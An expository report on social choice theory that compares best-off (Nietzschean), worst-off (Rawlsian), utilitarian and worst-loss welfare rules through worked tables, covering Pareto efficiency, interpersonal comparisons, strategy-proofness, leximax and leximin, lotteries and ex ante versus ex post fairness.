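# Judging a Group's Choice by Its Best-Off or Its Worst-Off Member: Nietzschean and Rawlsian Welfare Rules

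## Choosing one action for several agents

The best-off rule and the worst-off rule are two ways of choosing one action for a group of agents who want different things. The best-off rule scores each action by the welfare of the agent who does best under it, while the worst-off rule uses the welfare of the agent who does worst. Some economics teachers call the first rule "Nietzschean", and the second is usually called "Rawlsian". Both rules belong to social choice theory, which Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes as "the study of collective decision procedures". These procedures turn the votes, preferences or welfare of individuals into a collective result, such as a decision.

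A finite group of agents, numbered 1 to n, will take exactly one action from a set. An agent can be a person or a piece of software, as long as it has a utility function. For each action a, agent i's utility function gives a number u_i(a) that measures how well agent i fares if the group takes a. The utility vector of an action lists these numbers for all the agents in order.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives an example of where such numbers might come from. Four items, a, b, c and d, are divided among three agents. The first agent gets 10 units of utility from each item. The second values the items at 5, 23, 10 and 1 respectively and adds these values up, except that the full set is worth 100. The third has a utility of 25 whatever it receives, even if it receives nothing. Giving c to the first agent, a and b to the second and d to the third yields utilities of (10,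 28, 25). Giving everything to the first agent yields (40, 0, 25). Two people could accept all these numbers and still disagree about which division is better, since the highest utility rises from 28 to 40 while the lowest falls from 10 to 0.

A social welfare function settles the agents' disagreement by imposing a rule. The textbook chapter *15.2 General Equilibrium* defines it as a function that combines individuals' utility levels into a single measure. The group then takes the action with the best score. Endriss calls this approach welfarist because only the utilities count. Rights and past promises affect the score only if they change somebody's utility.

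### Four rules and one table

Three of the rules in this report use the utility vector directly:

- Best-off rule: choose the action with the highest value of max{u_1(a), …, u_n(a)}.
- Worst-off rule: choose the action with the highest value of min{u_1(a), …, u_n(a)}.
- Utilitarian rule: choose the action with the highest value of u_1(a) + … + u_n(a).

The worst-loss rule needs one more quantity. An agent's loss under an action is the utility it would have had under its favourite available action, minus the utility it actually gets:

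L_i(a) = (highest u_i(b) over all available actions b) − u_i(a)

The worst-loss rule chooses the action a that minimizes max{L_1(a), …, L_n(a)}. An agent can be badly off and still have zero loss if no available action would have been better for it.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must settle on one of four actions.

| Action | A | B | C | Highest utility | Lowest utility | Sum | Losses of A, B, C | Largest loss |
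|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 0, 8, 3 | 8 |
| Q | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 17 | 5, 0, 1 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6, 5, 0 | 6 |
| S | 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 3, 3, 1 | 3 |

The best-off rule compares the highest utilities, 10, 9, 4 and 7, and selects P. The worst-off rule compares the lowest, 1, 3, 4 and 3, and selects R. The sums are 12, 17, 12 and 16, so the utilitarian rule selects Q.

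An agent's loss is the difference between what it gets under its favourite action and what it gets under the chosen one. A's favourite is P, with 10; B's is Q, with 9; and C's is R, with 4. Under S, A loses 10 − 7 = 3, B loses 9 − 6 = 3 and C loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the largest loss is 3. The largest losses under P, Q and R are 8, 5 and 6, so the worst-loss rule selects S, although S is nobody's favourite.

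So the four rules give four different answers from the same twelve numbers. If one action were every agent's favourite, all four rules would rank it first. The table also shows how little the utilitarian rule depends on equality. It ranks P and R equally, because 10 + 1 + 1 and 4 + 4 + 4 are both 12. It ranks Q above S only because B's gain of 3 is larger than A's loss of 2.

Three of the rules are points on one scale. For positive utilities, we raise each agent's utility to some power t, average the results, and take the t-th root to get an action's score. At t = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks actions just as the sum does. As t grows, the largest utility dominates the average and the score approaches the maximum; as t falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the minimum. In the table, P has overtaken Q by t = 3, where the cubes add up to 1,002 for P and 881 for Q,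 and R has the highest score by t = −4. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), which describes this family of functions, associates the minimum with judging a society by its "most miserable citizen" and the maximum with judging it by its "most privileged citizen". It adds that welfare economists often exclude t > 1, the part of the scale that includes the best-off rule. The worst-loss rule is not on the scale, because its score for one action depends on what the other actions offer.

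### Where the names come from

"Nietzschean social welfare function" is a name used in teaching. *Micro 3 Homework*, an exercise sheet from the University of Warsaw, uses it for W = max{U_A, U_B}, which students must maximise when the attainable utilities of two types of people satisfy U_A + 2U_B = 200. If utilities cannot fall below zero, A gets 200 and B gets nothing, because favouring B would produce only 100. Under the Rawlsian formula, W = min{U_A, U_B}, each gets 66⅔.

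Researchers who study multi-agent systems (groups of interacting software agents) say "elitist" instead of "Nietzschean". *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* (Endriss and Maudet, 2004) defines elitist social welfare as the utility of the happiest agent and describes a society whose members cooperate to "support their champion". The label seems to have originated in this field, since *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) refers to elitist welfare as "our proposed notion". The same literature calls the worst-off rule "egalitarian", but "Rawlsian" remains current elsewhere, for example in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), which traces the minimum formula to John Rawls's theory of justice. The names "Nietzschean" and "Rawlsian" don't establish what Friedrich Nietzsche or John Rawls actually held.

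The third name, "maximax", comes from decision theory, where a single person must act without knowing which state of the world will occur or how probable each state is. If columns A, B and C stand for three states of the world instead of three agents, the arithmetic is the same. Maximax picks the row with the best possible outcome, and maximin picks the row whose worst outcome is least bad. The counterpart of the worst-loss rule is minimax regret.

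In the decision problem, however, all twelve numbers belong to the same person, who can presumably say which of two outcomes is better for her. In the group problem, the 10 belongs to A and the 9 to B, so anyone who prefers P based on those two numbers has to judge that A under P is better off than B under Q.

### The Pareto principle

The widely accepted Pareto principle avoids any such judgement. In its strong form, it holds that one action is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. We can check this one agent at a time, and as Endriss points out, we need only each agent's preference ranking. Suppose we add a fifth action, T = (10, 1, 0), to the table. P is better than T by the Pareto principle, because C does better under P while A and B do equally well under both.

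An action is Pareto efficient if no available alternative is better in this sense. P, Q, R and S are all Pareto efficient. P, Q and R are each some agent's sole favourite, so switching from one of them to any other action makes that agent worse off. Moving from S to P hurts B, and moving from S to Q or R hurts A. The Pareto principle therefore rules out T but does not help choose among the other four.

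The rules also differ in how fully they satisfy the Pareto principle. If an action makes every agent better off, all four rules rank it higher. But when some agents gain and the rest stay where they are, only the utilitarian rule always ranks the new action higher, because the other three can produce ties. The best-off rule gives P and T the same score, 10. The worst-off rule ties R with (4, 6, 4), and the worst-loss rule ties S with (7, 6, 2), whose largest loss is also 3. Endriss notes that some action is always both optimal under the best-off rule and Pareto efficient, so a suitable tie-break repairs the rule. Leximax and leximin refine the best-off and worst-off rules by breaking ties according to the next-best-off or next-worst-off agent.

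### Comparing one agent with another

All four rules for choosing among P, Q, R and S rely on interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one agent is better off than another or gains more. The agents' preferences alone do not supply these judgements. A utility function that represents one agent's preferences, even its preferences over gambles, has an arbitrary zero and unit, much as a temperature scale does. Doubling all of B's numbers leaves B's preferences unchanged, but the best-off rule then selects Q, where B has 18, over P, where A has 10. The rules can therefore be applied meaningfully to the table only if the three columns share a scale, at least in part.

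The rule determines how much of the well-being scale the agents must share. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, distinguish two kinds of comparison. Comparing levels means judging whether agent i is at least as well off under one action as agent j is under another. Comparing differences means judging whether the change in i's well-being between two outcomes is at least as large as the change in j's between two outcomes. Altering the table in two ways shows which kind of comparison each rule needs.

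| Alteration | Best-off rule | Worst-off rule | Worst-loss rule | Utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | R | S | Q |
| Add 10 to each of C's utilities | R | S | S | Q |
| Replace A's 10 under P by 20 | P | R | P | P |

Adding 10 to every number in C's column leaves all gains and losses unchanged but changes where C stands relative to A and B. The worst-loss and utilitarian rules give the same answers as before. The best-off rule now selects R, where C has 14, and the worst-off rule selects S, where the lowest utility is 6. If we instead replace the 10 by 20, all twelve positions stay in the same order, but the gap between the top position and the rest widens. The best-off and worst-off rules then give their original answers, while the worst-loss and utilitarian rules switch to P, because A's loss under S grows from 3 to 13 and the sum for P grows from 12 to 22.

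The best-off and worst-off rules require comparing agents' welfare levels, while the worst-loss and utilitarian rules require comparing how much each agent's welfare differs between actions. No rule needs both kinds of comparison, but using all four rules does.

People have long disputed whether it makes sense to compare well-being between individuals. Endriss uses such comparisons throughout but concedes that it may be unreasonable to say that one person's appreciation of chocolate exceeds another's appreciation of pumpkin pie. Adler and Decancq answer with the Same History Principle, which says that two individuals are equally well off if they have the same history, meaning the same attributes (income, health and so on) and the same preferences. Anyone who denies this must hold that two people can differ in well-being even when they are alike in everything that determines it. The principle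 also allows differences in well-being to be compared between people, by substituting one person's histories for another's. Suppose Stacey's well-being differs more between outcomes x and y than between z and w, and Thom has the same histories in two other outcomes as Stacey has in z and w. Then Stacey's well-being differs more between x and y than Thom's does between those two outcomes.

This is persuasive, but it covers only agents with the same preferences. A, B and C want different things, so the principle cannot be applied to them without a method for putting different preferences on one scale. Adler and Decancq examine two such methods, one based on people's rankings of their possible circumstances and the other on their preferences over lotteries.

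Not every collective decision depends on solving that problem. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the once popular claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading, but defends a broader version of it. A majority vote between P and Q requires only the information that A prefers P and that B and C prefer Q, but the four rules defined here require more.

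## Why the best-off rule amounts to obeying one agent

Applying the best-off rule seems to require a look at everybody's welfare under every action, but there is a shortcut. Note the most that each agent could get from any available action, and call this number the agent's peak. Then find the agent with the highest peak and take that agent's favourite action. The shortcut works because the two maximisations can trade places:

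max_a max_i u_i(a) = max_i max_a u_i(a)

In a table with a row for each action and a column for each agent, the left side is the largest of the row maxima, and the right side is the largest of the column maxima. Both equal the largest number in the table. Formally, u_i(a) never exceeds agent i's peak, which never exceeds the highest peak, so the left side is no larger than the right. The same argument with rows and columns exchanged gives the opposite inequality.

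In the previous section's table, the utilities of A, B and C were (10, 1, 1) under P, (5, 9, 3) under Q, (4, 4, 4) under R and (7, 6, 3) under S. A's peak is 10, B's is 9 and C's is 4, and either route leads to A's 10 under P.

The scores agree, and so do the chosen actions. Suppose action a has the best score, M, and agent i gets M. No action gives i more than M, because M is the largest number in the table, so a is i's favourite. Following the best-off rule therefore means picking one agent and doing what that agent likes best. If two agents can each get M, obeying either is optimal.

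*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* also notes that if a group is dividing goods and nobody minds having more of them, the best-off rule gives everything to whoever values the full set most. In the four-item example from Endriss's lecture notes, the full set is worth 40 to the first agent, 100 to the second and 25 to the third, so the second agent takes all four items. The utilities are then (0, 100, 25).

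An organiser who trusts the agents needs only one number from each of them and then the name of one agent's favourite action. If we lowered B's and C's utilities under P from 1 to −1,000, the rule would still select P.

The best-off rule amounts to obeying one agent when choosing an action, but not when ranking all of them. The rule ranks the actions P, Q, S, R, while A ranks them P, S, Q, R. The rule puts Q ahead of S because B gets 9 from Q. Which agent the group obeys also depends on which actions are available. If P became unavailable, A's peak would fall to 7 and the group would have to obey B.

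### When every favourite scores 1

The choice of P over Q depends on putting A and B on one scale. A seemingly neutral way to do that is to assign 1 to each agent's favourite action and 0 to its least favourite. We subtract the agent's lowest utility from each of its utilities, then divide by the difference between its highest and lowest. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) write voters' utilities in this form in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*.

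| Action | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1/6 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 1/2 | 5/8 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

P, Q and R now tie, and only S loses, even though S is the only action that leaves every agent at least halfway up its own scale.

In any group, once every peak is rescaled to 1, the best-off rule selects exactly those actions that are somebody's favourite. Voting theorists call this rule omninomination, and *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) analyses it among others. The rule gives little guidance, because it eliminates nothing if every action is somebody's favourite, and an action it does eliminate may be the most sensible one. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters facing 1,001 alternatives, where each voter has a different favourite and all of them agree on the second-best. The rescaled best-off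 rule would leave 1,000 alternatives tied and reject only the common second choice, even if every voter valued it at 0.99 and everybody else's favourite at nearly 0.

A different scale can break the tie, but it also changes the reason for obeying the chosen agent. Suppose we set each agent's lowest utility to 0 and make its utilities add up to 1. The peaks of A, B and C become 0.60, 0.50 and 0.43, and the group obeys A again, this time because A's utility is the most concentrated on a single action. Without a comparison of peaks between agents, the rule only requires the group to do what some agent likes best, and the rule doesn't specify how to make that comparison.

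### Three ways of choosing whom to obey

Obeying the agent with the highest peak differs from dictatorship because any agent can occupy that position. If A and B exchanged utility functions, the rule would still select P, but B would enjoy it instead of A. The terminology makes the two easy to confuse, since Endriss lists the best-off and worst-off rules among the "k-rank dictators", which score an action by the utility of whoever is kth from the bottom. For the best-off rule k is n, and for the worst-off rule it is 1.

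In a dictatorship, as the economist Kenneth Arrow used the term, the person who decides is fixed in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes it as a procedure under which social preferences "must always agree with the strict preferences of some one individual". If C is the dictator, the group chooses R whatever A and B want and however much they want it. This is plainly unfair, but it has one technical advantage over the best-off rule, since nobody has to compare C's welfare with anyone else's.

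The group could also obey an agent drawn at random. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, calls this random dictatorship. The probability of choosing each alternative is proportional to the number of agents who rank it first. This rule too needs no interpersonal comparisons. Brandt considers it highly fair when every agent has the same chance of being drawn, and researchers use versions of it to assign objects to people.

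Choosing a dictator at random from A, B and C gives P, Q and R a one-third chance each. A's expected utility is then (10 + 5 + 4)/3 = 6⅓, B's is 4⅔ and C's is 2⅔. Under S they would get 7, 6 and 3 for certain, so all three would prefer S to the draw. But the draw never produces S, and neither does the rescaled best-off rule.

### Exaggerated reports

So far we have assumed that the group knows everyone's utilities. If it has to ask for them, the best-off rule rewards exaggeration. If B claims that Q is worth 11 to it, the group takes Q instead of P, and B's true utility rises from 1 to 9. A's best reply is to claim 12 for P. Without an upper limit, the claims can keep rising indefinitely. With a limit of 100, each agent claims 100 for its favourite, and P, Q and R tie as they did after rescaling.

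The outcome then depends on the tie-break. If the group draws one of the agents at random, the rule is random dictatorship. If it draws one of the tied actions instead, an agent can again gain by lying. Suppose two agents like x best and a third likes z best, so that x and z each have a probability of one half. The first agent values x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0. If it names y as its favourite, the draw is among x, y and z, and its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.63.

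A fixed dictator has no reason to lie because it gets its favourite action by naming it. The other agents have no reason to lie because nobody acts on their reports. Under random dictatorship, an agent's report matters only if that agent is drawn, and then it does best by telling the truth. Dutta and colleagues observe that each agent's chance of being drawn also doesn't depend on what anyone reports. Under the highest-peak policy, however, an agent can make the policy more likely to obey it by claiming a higher peak.

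A procedure is strategy-proof if no agent can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a scheme that uses ranked ballots, and no chance, to select a single alternative is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial or has at most two possible outcomes (restated in Gibbard 1977, *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*).

Asking agents for something other than rankings will not make honesty safe under the best-off rule. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves a more general result about games. Whatever the players' utilities, only a "trivial" game can guarantee every player a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. These theorems assume that agents might have any preferences at all, so a group that can rule some preferences out in advance may do better.

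Allowing chance expands the set of strategy-proof rules only slightly. Gibbard's 1977 paper lists drawing one ballot from a hat and following it among its "unattractive" examples of strategy-proof schemes. He then proved that, with three or more alternatives, a strategy-proof scheme must be a lottery over dictators if it never picks an alternative when everyone prefers some other one. Aanund Hylland extended the conclusion to schemes in which voters report numerical utilities, and Dutta and colleagues supplied a simpler proof. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the result to set-valued choice.

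The example of S illustrates a drawback of strategy-proof schemes. Gibbard showed that if we also require that no other lottery be better for everyone, only a fixed dictator remains. Lederer (2025) points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that such schemes also sometimes select an alternative that all voters but one rank last. P is an example, since B and C both rank it last and a random dictator selects it a third of the time.

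Lederer responds by requiring honesty only from voters with certain utility functions. One of his schemes picks the favourite of a majority if there is one, and otherwise draws evenly from everybody's favourites. Voters who value their first choice far above their second have no incentive to lie under this scheme. That might describe agents with a single overriding goal, but not agents who would happily settle for a compromise.

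Berker and colleagues measure what a group gives up by rejecting dictatorship. They ask how many extra copies of its honest vote a voter would need to do as well as it could by lying. Under any rule that doesn't use chance, treats all voters equally, and lets every candidate win some election, there is an electorate size at which a lie can be worth at least m − 2 extra honest votes, where m is the number of candidates. With four actions as the candidates, a lie can be worth two extra votes.

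### Lotteries cannot raise the score

Random dictatorship may be fair, but a group that wants the highest possible expected utility for its best-off agent has no use for lotteries. If a lottery p selects action a with probability p(a), agent i's expected utility is

U_i(p) = Σ_a p(a) u_i(a)

This is linear in the probabilities. The lottery's score, F(p) = max_i U_i(p), is the highest of several linear functions and is therefore convex, which means that a mixture never scores more than the corresponding average of the scores of its parts. Hence

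F(p) ≤ Σ_a p(a) max_i u_i(a) ≤ max_a max_i u_i(a)

and some single action does at least as well as any lottery.

If a coin toss decides between P and Q, A expects 7.5, B expects 5 and C expects 2. The coin toss therefore scores 7.5, although P alone scores 10 and Q alone scores 9. It scores lower because it splits the probability between two agents' favourites, so neither agent is sure of getting its own. The random dictator scores only 6⅓, which is below even the 7 that S scores. A lottery can match the best single action only if every action it might select is a favourite of the same highest-peak agent.

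The middle expression in the inequality is the expected value of the highest utility, which is 9.5 for the coin toss. It is a different quantity from F(p), and it matters when nobody knows in advance which agent will do best, as in the case Endriss and Maudet have in mind for software agents.

### Ties and leximax

The best-off rule can violate the strong Pareto principle when the obeyed agent has two favourite actions. Suppose two actions give agents A, B and C welfare of (10, 1, 1) and (10, 5, 5). A is indifferent between them, so the rule ranks them equally, although B and C both do better under the second.

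One remedy is what Gibbard calls a serial dictatorship, in which a "prime henchman" chooses from among the dictator's favourites. Brandt describes a random version, in which the agents take turns in a random order and each narrows the remaining alternatives to its favourites.

Leximax compares utilities by rank instead of by named agent. It sorts each action's utilities from highest to lowest and chooses the action with the higher utility at the first place where the lists differ. It prefers (10, 5, 5) to (10, 1, 1) because they tie in first place and 5 is higher than 1 in second. The two remedies can disagree. Given (10, 5, 2) and (10, 3, 9), B as henchman would choose the first action, which gives B 5 instead of 3, while leximax would choose the second, whose second-highest utility is 9 instead of 5.

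Leximax satisfies the strong Pareto principle. Suppose one action is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone. If each action's utilities are listed from highest to lowest, every entry in the first action's list is at least as high as the matching entry in the second's. The lists must differ because the first has a larger sum, so the first difference between them favours the better action.

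Leximax also breaks the three-way tie in the rescaled table. The ordered lists are (1, 0, 0) for P, (1, 2/3, 1/6) for Q and (1, 3/8, 0) for R. Q wins because its second-best-off agent is better off than P's or R's. S still loses because its best score is only 2/3.

Leximax repairs the rule only slightly, because the next-best-off agent's welfare counts only when the two outcomes tie exactly at every higher position. Leximax ranks (10.01, 0, 0) above (10, 9.99, 9.99). It is still elitist when the top position is tied, ranking (10, 9, 0) above (10, 8, 8).

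### When obedience costs the others little

Obeying one agent does little harm to another if their utilities are close. Suppose the utilities of agents i and j never differ by more than e, so that |u_i(a) − u_j(a)| ≤ e for every available action a. The group obeys i and takes i's favourite, a*, while j would have preferred b. Then

u_j(a*) ≥ u_i(a*) − e ≥ u_i(b) − e ≥ u_j(b) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because the two utility functions are close, and the middle step holds because i likes a* at least as much as b. So j's loss, u_j(b) − u_j(a*), is at most 2e.

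In general we can't improve on that figure. Let e be 1, and suppose i gets 5.01 from x and 5 from y, while j gets 4.01 from x and 6 from y. Obeying i means taking x, which gives j 1.99 less than y would. By making i's preference for x weaker, we can bring j's loss as close to 2 as we like.

In this example, though, the best-off rule would obey j, whose peak of 6 is the higher one. If i has the highest peak, then u_i(a*) is at least u_j(b), and the chain becomes shorter:

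u_j(a*) ≥ u_i(a*) − e ≥ u_j(b) − e

The best-off rule therefore costs the other agent at most e, while a fixed or random dictator can cost it nearly 2e.

Both guarantees require the two agents' utilities to be close on every available action, which is a demanding condition. A and B have equal utilities under R and differ by only 1 under S, but they differ by 9 under P. So e is 9, and the guarantee only limits B's loss under the best-off rule to 9. B actually loses 8. The group chooses P because A does exceptionally well there. An action that is exceptionally good for one agent may well be one on which the agents' utilities differ widely, so agreement about ordinary options is weak protection.

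When agents divide goods among themselves, e tends to be large, because what one agent receives, another goes without. In Endriss's example, the first agent loses 40 when the second takes all four items. The third agent loses nothing, even though its utility is only 25 and the second's is 100, because it gets 25 from any division. An agent loses little or nothing under another's rule if it wants nearly the same things or doesn't care which action the group takes.

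## How the worst-off rule works

Under the worst-off rule, the group finds the lowest utility that any agent gets from each action, then takes the action for which this number is highest. In the first section's table, the lowest utilities are 1 for P, 3 for Q, 4 for R and 3 for S, so the group takes R.

R is also the favourite of C, the agent with the lowest peak. But the worst-off rule does not always choose that agent's favourite, so the shortcut for the best-off rule has no mirror image here. For example, such a shortcut fails if we add 10 to each of C's utilities, as in the first section.

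| Action | A | B | C | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| S | 7 | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The worst-off rule now selects S. B has the lowest peak, at 9, and obeying B means choosing Q, which gives A only 5. S is nobody's favourite, so no policy of obeying a single agent leads to it.

Two maximisations can trade places, but a maximisation and a minimisation in general cannot. All we have is an inequality:

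max_a min_i u_i(a) ≤ min_i max_a u_i(a)

The inequality holds because the lowest utility under an action is no higher than any particular agent's utility under it, which is no higher than that agent's peak. In the altered table, the inequality is 6 ≤ 9. The left side is at least t if one action gives every agent at least t. The right side is at least t if every agent has some action, possibly a different one for each, that gives it at least t. At t = 9, P gives A enough, Q gives B enough and all four actions give C enough, but no single action gives everyone at least 9. The two sides are equal only if the agent with the lowest peak has a favourite action that leaves nobody else below that peak. R was such an action in the original table.

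One number from each agent is therefore not enough. An organiser could ask every agent which actions give it a utility of at least t, keep the actions that all of them name, and raise t until no action is left. In effect, every agent has a veto at every level of t. If A's utility under S fell from 7 to 4, the group would switch to Q, even though A was not the worst-off agent under S. Large gains for the best-off agent have no such effect. If A's utility under P rose from 10 to a million, the group would still choose S.

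### Ties and leximin

Ties are common because only the lowest number counts. If R is unavailable in the original table, Q and S tie at 3. Leximin, as Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024) define it in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, breaks the tie as leximax does, but sorts each action's utilities from lowest to highest. The lists are (3, 5, 9) for Q and (3, 6, 7) for S, so leximin selects S because its second number is higher, although Q has the larger sum.

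Leximin satisfies the strong Pareto principle for the same reason that leximax does, but it is not continuous. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, describe the choice between the worst-off rule and leximin as generally a choice between continuity and strong Pareto. For example, leximin ranks (3.01, 4, 4) above (3, 100, 100), and would still do so if the 3.01 were 3.0001. If it were exactly 3, the ranking would reverse. The worst-off rule has no such jump, because the difference between the two scores shrinks smoothly to a tie as the 3.01 falls to 3.

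### Lotteries and the least favourable weights

Under the worst-off rule, a lottery over actions can sometimes beat the best single action, which is impossible under the best-off rule. The worst-off rule scores a lottery p by the lowest of the agents' expected utilities, min_i U_i(p). This score is concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions of p. A mixture therefore scores at least as much as the average of its parts' scores, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture.

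Finding the best lottery is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. We choose the probabilities p(a) and a number t so as to

maximise t, subject to
Σ_a p(a) u_i(a) ≥ t for every agent i,
Σ_a p(a) = 1, and p(a) ≥ 0 for every action a.

In the altered table, the optimal lottery picks S with probability 4/5 and Q with probability 1/5. A then expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, B expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6, and C gets 13, so the score rises from 6 to 6.6. Kawase and Sumita (2020), in *On the Max-Min Fair Stochastic Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, note that when n agents divide goods, some optimal lottery mixes at most n + 1 allocations, however many are possible.

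We can check that 6.6 is the best possible score by giving the agents non-negative weights w_i that add up to 1. A weighted average of expected utilities is never below the lowest of them, so no lottery can score more than the highest weighted sum that a single action achieves. With weights of 3/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 0 for C, the weighted sums are 6.4 for P, 6.6 for Q, 4 for R and 6.6 for S, so no lottery can score more than 6.6.

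John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that weights like these always exist:

max_p min_i U_i(p) = min_w max_a Σ_i w_i u_i(a)

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains the theorem in terms of a game between a player who maximises a number and an adversary who minimises it. Under certain convexity conditions, it doesn't matter who moves first. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, applies the theorem to a game in which one player designs a society and an opponent then decides which member the designer will become. The weights are the probabilities with which the opponent chooses each member.

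The right-hand side is a utilitarian calculation with the weights set to make the best achievable sum as small as possible. In this sense, the worst-off rule is equivalent to utilitarianism with the least favourable weights. The weights depend on which actions are available. In the original table, no lottery can give C more than 4, so all the weight falls on C and the rule maximises C's expected utility. The weights alone don't determine the lottery. A utilitarian with weights of 3/5 and 2/5 is indifferent between Q, S and every mixture of them, but only the 4-to-1 mixture gives A and B equal expectations.

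The best-off rule uses the most favourable weights instead. Its score is max_w max_a Σ_i w_i u_i(a), which is reached by putting all the weight on the agent who can attain the highest utility. An ordinary utilitarian weights all agents equally, whatever the actions are. Hartman and colleagues prove that such a utilitarian never needs to randomise.

### One prize and two agents

Suppose two agents want a single indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Whichever agent wins, the lowest utility is 0, so the worst-off rule ranks awarding the prize no higher than throwing it away. A coin toss gives each agent an expected utility of 1/2, so the rule prefers it. If the prize is worth 2 to one agent and 3 to the other, Kawase and Sumita calculate that the best lottery favors the agent who gains less from winning, with a 3/5 chance against the other's 2/5, so that each expects 6/5.

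Yet once the coin has landed, someone still has 0. Whether the toss helped depends on when we look for the worst-off agent:

- Ex ante (before the draw): take each agent's expected utility, then the lowest of these. The coin toss scores 1/2.
- Ex post (after the draw): take the lowest utility in each possible outcome, then the expected value of these. The coin toss scores 0.

The ex post score never exceeds the ex ante score. It is the average of the scores of the actions in the lottery, so a group that uses the ex post version never needs to randomise. Under a rule that adds up utilities, the two scores are equal, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expectations (*Fair Division of Lotteries*, 2026).

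Whether the two versions lead to the same choice can depend on how much a compromise is worth. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, start with two actions worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which the only optimal policy under the ex ante version is a 50–50 mixture. They then add a third action worth (2/3, 2/3), which is optimal under both versions although it is neither beneficiary's favourite. If the third action were worth only 0.4 to each beneficiary, the mixture would be better under the ex ante version, by 0.5 to 0.4, but the third action would still be better under the ex post version, by 0.4 to 0.

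The ex ante version is also easier to combine with honest reporting, at least in simple settings. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies where to place one facility when each agent wants it nearby. If two agents are 2 units apart, a random dictator puts the facility at one agent's location, so each agent's expected distance is 1 unit. Ex ante, this is as good as the midpoint. Ex post, it is twice as bad as the midpoint, because one agent always ends up 2 units away. For any number of agents on a line, choosing the leftmost or rightmost report by a coin toss gives nobody a reason to lie and is optimal ex ante. Under the ex post version, the best mechanism that keeps reports honest can guarantee only that the greatest distance is at most 1.5 times the optimum. The ex ante version loses this advantage in spaces with many dimensions, where neither version allows much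 improvement on the factor of 2 that a fixed dictator guarantees.

### Diamond's objection and the mixed answer

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case like the prize to criticise John Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates it as a choice between one policy for certain and a 50–50 lottery over two policies. A utilitarian who weights both agents equally is indifferent, while a basic concern for fairness favours the lottery. With the prize, the sum of expected utilities is 1 whether we toss a coin or name the winner. The ex ante worst-off rule favours the coin toss, as Diamond did, because the toss scores 1/2 and naming the winner scores 0. The ex post version is indifferent, like the utilitarian, because both procedures score 0.

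Mongin and Pivato add a third policy, in which the two agents share the same fate, and compare all three.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Ex ante | Ex post | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Fixed winner | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mongin and Pivato hold that an egalitarian should rank the policies in the order shown. The coin toss beats the fixed winner because it equalises prospects, and the shared fate beats the coin toss because it also equalises results. Neither version of the rule alone produces this ranking, but a weighted average of the two does, and they recommend such an average.

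Their other example shows that the choice of version matters for ordinary policy. Person 1 falls ill with probability 3/10, and person 2 faces no risk. Without insurance, person 1 gets −1 if ill and 4 if healthy, and person 2 gets 2.5 either way. With insurance, person 1 gets 1 if ill and 3 if healthy, and person 2 gets 2 either way. The ex ante version rejects insurance because the lower of the two people's expected amounts falls from 2.5 to 2. The ex post version accepts it because the expected value of the lower amount rises from 1.45 to 1.7. The two versions disagree whenever the probability of illness is between 1/5 and 2/5.

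No ranking can fully satisfy both versions. Suppose we judge every person's prospects by one standard, whatever happens to the others, and judge the distribution in every state of the world by one standard, whatever happens in other states. Mongin and Pivato prove that any continuous ranking that meets these demands, and always counts more as better, must come from a weighted sum, which gives no special priority to the worst-off.

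The mixed rule's weak point is that it ranks the shared fate above the coin toss. Each agent has the same even chance of the prize under both, so neither has a reason of its own to prefer one to the other. If the coin toss is for a slightly better prize, worth 1.02, each agent expects 0.51 from it and only 0.5 from the shared fate, so both prefer the coin toss. The equal average still ranks the shared fate higher, 0.5 to 0.255. A group that uses the mixed rule must therefore sometimes overrule its members' unanimous preference to avoid an unequal result.

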